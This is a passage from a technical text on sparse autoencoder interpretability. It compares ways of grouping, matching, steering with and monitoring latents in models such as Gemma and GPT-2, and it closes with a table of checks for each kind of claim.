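Optimal transport was only slightly better than grouping by a language model, by 0.02 for Gemma and 0.03 for GPT-2, and the 90% confidence intervals overlapped for both models. But optimal transport could handle the larger circuits, which were too long for the language model's context window.

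The test favors groups that are easy to describe, whether or not their latents have similar effects. The distance doesn't measure effects either. If two latents fire most strongly on the same tokens with the same weights, their distance is zero, even if one raises the logit for "Austin" and the other lowers it.

#### Checking the effects

Opposing effects like these are common. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, often found components with similar inputs but opposite contributions to the output. Their own grouping method therefore compares both. They worked with neurons, but the method also applies to latents. For each component, they estimate how much each input token contributes to its activation and how much it contributes to the logit of each likely answer. If a is the cosine between two components' input profiles and b is the cosine between their output profiles, with negative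 values replaced by zero, their similarity on one prompt is the harmonic mean

2ab/(a + b).

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the similarity is 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5. If the output profiles have a negative cosine, the similarity is zero no matter how alike the inputs are.

Arora and colleagues tested the method on questions about state capitals. With 64 groups, almost none of the pairs within a group had entirely opposing effects. When they joined the two profiles into one vector and used standard clustering methods, 10% to 23% of the pairs did. But even the better groups weren't sharply separated. Their silhouette score was 0.19, where 1 means tight, distinct groups and 0 means overlapping ones.

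The method also averages only over prompts in which both components are part of the circuit, so two components that appear together on one prompt out of a hundred can score as highly as two that always appear together.

Merging latents with opposite effects can make a circuit hard to interpret. If one latent adds 3 to the logit for "Austin" and another subtracts 2, the merged node adds only 1 and looks unimportant. Ablating the whole node would not reveal the conflict. Before merging latents, researchers should therefore ablate each one separately on the prompt and check that they change the same later nodes in the same direction. A group that passes this check may be valid only for that prompt. For example, the three "Digital" latents might need to be separate in a graph about letter case.

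### Choosing latents to steer with

A latent used for steering needs to have the right effect on the output. Researchers often choose one by its explanation or by the passages that activate it, but these can fail to predict its effect, as with the latent for "primary" that made Gemma repeat "school".

Arad and colleagues scored this effect with the prompt "In my experience,". They computed

P = (1 − r/V) p

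for the highest-ranked token from the latent's 20-token list, where r is its rank in the model's output, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary. A latent's output score is how much P rises when they amplify the latent.

Dropping latents with output scores below 0.9 improved steering, raising the average number of listed tokens in each steered text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Dropping the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. This test is somewhat circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

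AxBench, a benchmark, is a more independent test. A language model judges whether the steered text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the score rose from 0.293 without filtering to 0.546 with a cut-off of 0.1, and in layer 31 it rose from 0.387 to 0.470. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, mostly relative to the lower scores in the original AxBench study. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead of steering scored about 1.07 in both layers. The filtered scores also cover only concepts whose latents passed the filter, so filtering doesn't help someone whose concept has no suitable latent.

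A few latents scored highly on both input and output but were not always good for steering. One has "contact" at the top of its token list, but steering with it made the model write "lenses" over and over. Its explanation would probably be about contact, and "lenses" is related to "contact" mainly because the two words often appear next to each other.

#### Why the context matters

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why the same intervention can work in one context and fail in another. They represent a concept by a set of tokens and ask how much a small step v in the activation raises the total probability of those tokens. To a first approximation, the increase is

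σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv),

where J is the Jacobian from the activation to the logits, and r is 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

- Capacity, σ_p(Jv), is how much the step changes the logits relative to one another.
- Responsiveness, σ_p(r), is how easily the concept's probability can change in this context.
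- Alignment, Corr_p(r, Jv), is how well the change in the logits favours the concept's tokens over the others.

If the concept's tokens have a total probability P, responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)). This is 0.3 when P is 10%, but only about 0.03 when P is 0.1%. With a capacity of 0.2 and an alignment of 0.5, the estimated increase would be 3 percentage points when P is 10% and about 0.3 when P is 0.1%. It's therefore hard to promote a concept whose tokens are very unlikely in the current context.

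Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering suppressed the concept. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the increase in probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%.

The experiments used directions learned from labelled examples, not SAE latents, so the percentages may differ for latents. But the formula applies to any direction, including a decoder vector. It suggests that testing a latent on one neutral prompt, as Arad and colleagues did, may not predict how it will behave on other prompts. Hoang and colleagues' Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis also found that removing a latent rarely has effects in one consistent direction. Researchers should therefore test a latent on several prompts of the kind it will be used on.

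Decoder cosine can still help find more candidates. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents whose activations best predict a behaviour is not the best way to choose which ones to steer with. Latents whose directions were similar to the direction of a probe for the behaviour (a simple classifier trained on activations) tended to steer about equally well. Once one latent has passed a test of its effects, its close neighbours by direction are worth testing too.

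### Choosing latents to monitor

A latent used for monitoring must fire whenever the monitored property is present, but it doesn't need to affect the output. The best direction for monitoring can therefore differ from the best direction for steering. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions that strongly affect the output, median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by 3%. The small loss in accuracy suggests that one direction can often work reasonably well for both.

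Splitting makes it harder to find all the latents for a concept. Bhalla and colleagues used latents to stop a model from learning formatting habits such as bold text. This affected untargeted formatting less than other methods did, but it also reduced formatting less overall. They suggest that bold may have separate latents in different contexts, such as Markdown and LaTeX, so a selection could miss some of them.

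Adding a second latent helps only if it detects cases the first one misses. Two latents that each detect 80% of cases would together detect 96% if their misses were independent, but only 80% if they missed the same cases. Their explanations could be identical either way, so telling these situations apart requires checking which examples each latent misses.

### Calling latents the same

Whether a latent in one dictionary is "the same" as a latent in another depends heavily on the measure. In their consistency study, Song and colleagues found fairly high agreement between training runs using decoder cosine, but Li found that many pairs matched by direction had different effects.

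Cao and colleagues found a similar disagreement when they matched latents across layers. A language model described each latent and judged whether the matched descriptions were similar. They also replaced latents with their matches and measured the model's prediction loss, where lower is better:

| Layers compared | Method of matching | Similar descriptions | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | Optimal transport | 68.2% | 3.775 |
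| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | Decoder cosine | 66.2% | 3.774 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | Optimal transport | 58.6% | 2.74784 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | Decoder cosine | 20.4% | 2.74774 |

For Gemma, optimal transport found almost three times as many matches with similar descriptions as decoder cosine did, but decoder cosine gave a very slightly lower loss. The loss test may not be sensitive enough to separate the methods, since even the set of matches with the fewest similar descriptions barely changed the loss. The description test may favour optimal transport, because both rely on the text that activates a latent.

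The choice of SAE may also explain why decoder cosine did so much worse on Gemma. The GPT-2 SAEs read the residual stream, which carries information from one layer to the next. The Gemma SAEs read the output of each layer's MLP, and there is less reason to expect two MLPs to write the same direction.

A test with volunteers gives better evidence for optimal transport. It used latents that are active on additions of two one-digit numbers. Plotting a latent's activation for all 100 additions shows what it responds to, such as a first number of 5. The explanation "arithmetic" would fit many of these latents, but their plots can be quite different. The volunteers ranked the matches from optimal transport well above the others, without knowing which method had proposed each match.

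Anyone who says that two latents are the same should specify whether they mean the same direction, the same activating inputs or the same effect.

### Text neighbours as a source of hypotheses

The best argument for using text neighbours to generate hypotheses is that a hypothesis can be worth testing even if it is probably wrong. Suppose that one in 10,000 random pairs of latents has a particular relation, compared with one in 20 pairs with similar explanations. Then 95% of the pairs suggested by text would lack the relation, but testing one of them would still be 500 times as likely to find it as testing a random pair.

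Grouping latents by their descriptions can work well. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* gives the descriptions to a language model and has it group the latents into supernodes. In automatic tests, these groups were as interpretable as those made by humans. The method also found groups for intermediate reasoning steps. For example, to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model being interpreted has to identify the state first. The method found a group for this step in 97 of 100 prompts of this kind.

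It did so even though it ignored each latent's layer, token position and connections to other latents. The method can also find groups that a person might not think to look for, such as ones about rivers in a graph for a prompt that didn't mention water. This makes it useful for deciding which graphs to study, but someone still has to check the effects before treating a group as one step in the computation.

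Explanation text can also help generate hypotheses when it disagrees with another measure. The search for unexpected pairs in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* keeps only pairs with very different explanations, which filters out obvious ones such as "dog" and "pet". In 5,000 internet comments, this search linked offensive language with race, gender and religion. A language model then checked the comments themselves and confirmed most of the links.

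Searching only by text would miss related latents with unrelated explanations, so it's better to take candidates from geometry as well. Whatever the source of the candidates, the claim determines which test they have to pass:

| Claim | Measure needed | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| These latents cover a topic | Explanation similarity to find them, then firing on relevant texts | Count new texts on the topic that activate none of them |
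| The model groups these concepts | Decoder cosine or co-activation, with the dictionary and texts stated | Compare with random pairs that fire about as often, and repeat with another seed |
| These latents form one node | Similarity of both inputs and effects | Ablate each latent separately on the prompts in question |
| This latent can steer the model | Effect on the output | Amplify it on several prompts of the intended kind |
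| These latents can monitor a property | Firing when the property is present | Measure misses and false alarms across the expected languages and formats |
| These are the same latent | The measure named in the claim | Test the match with at least one other measure |
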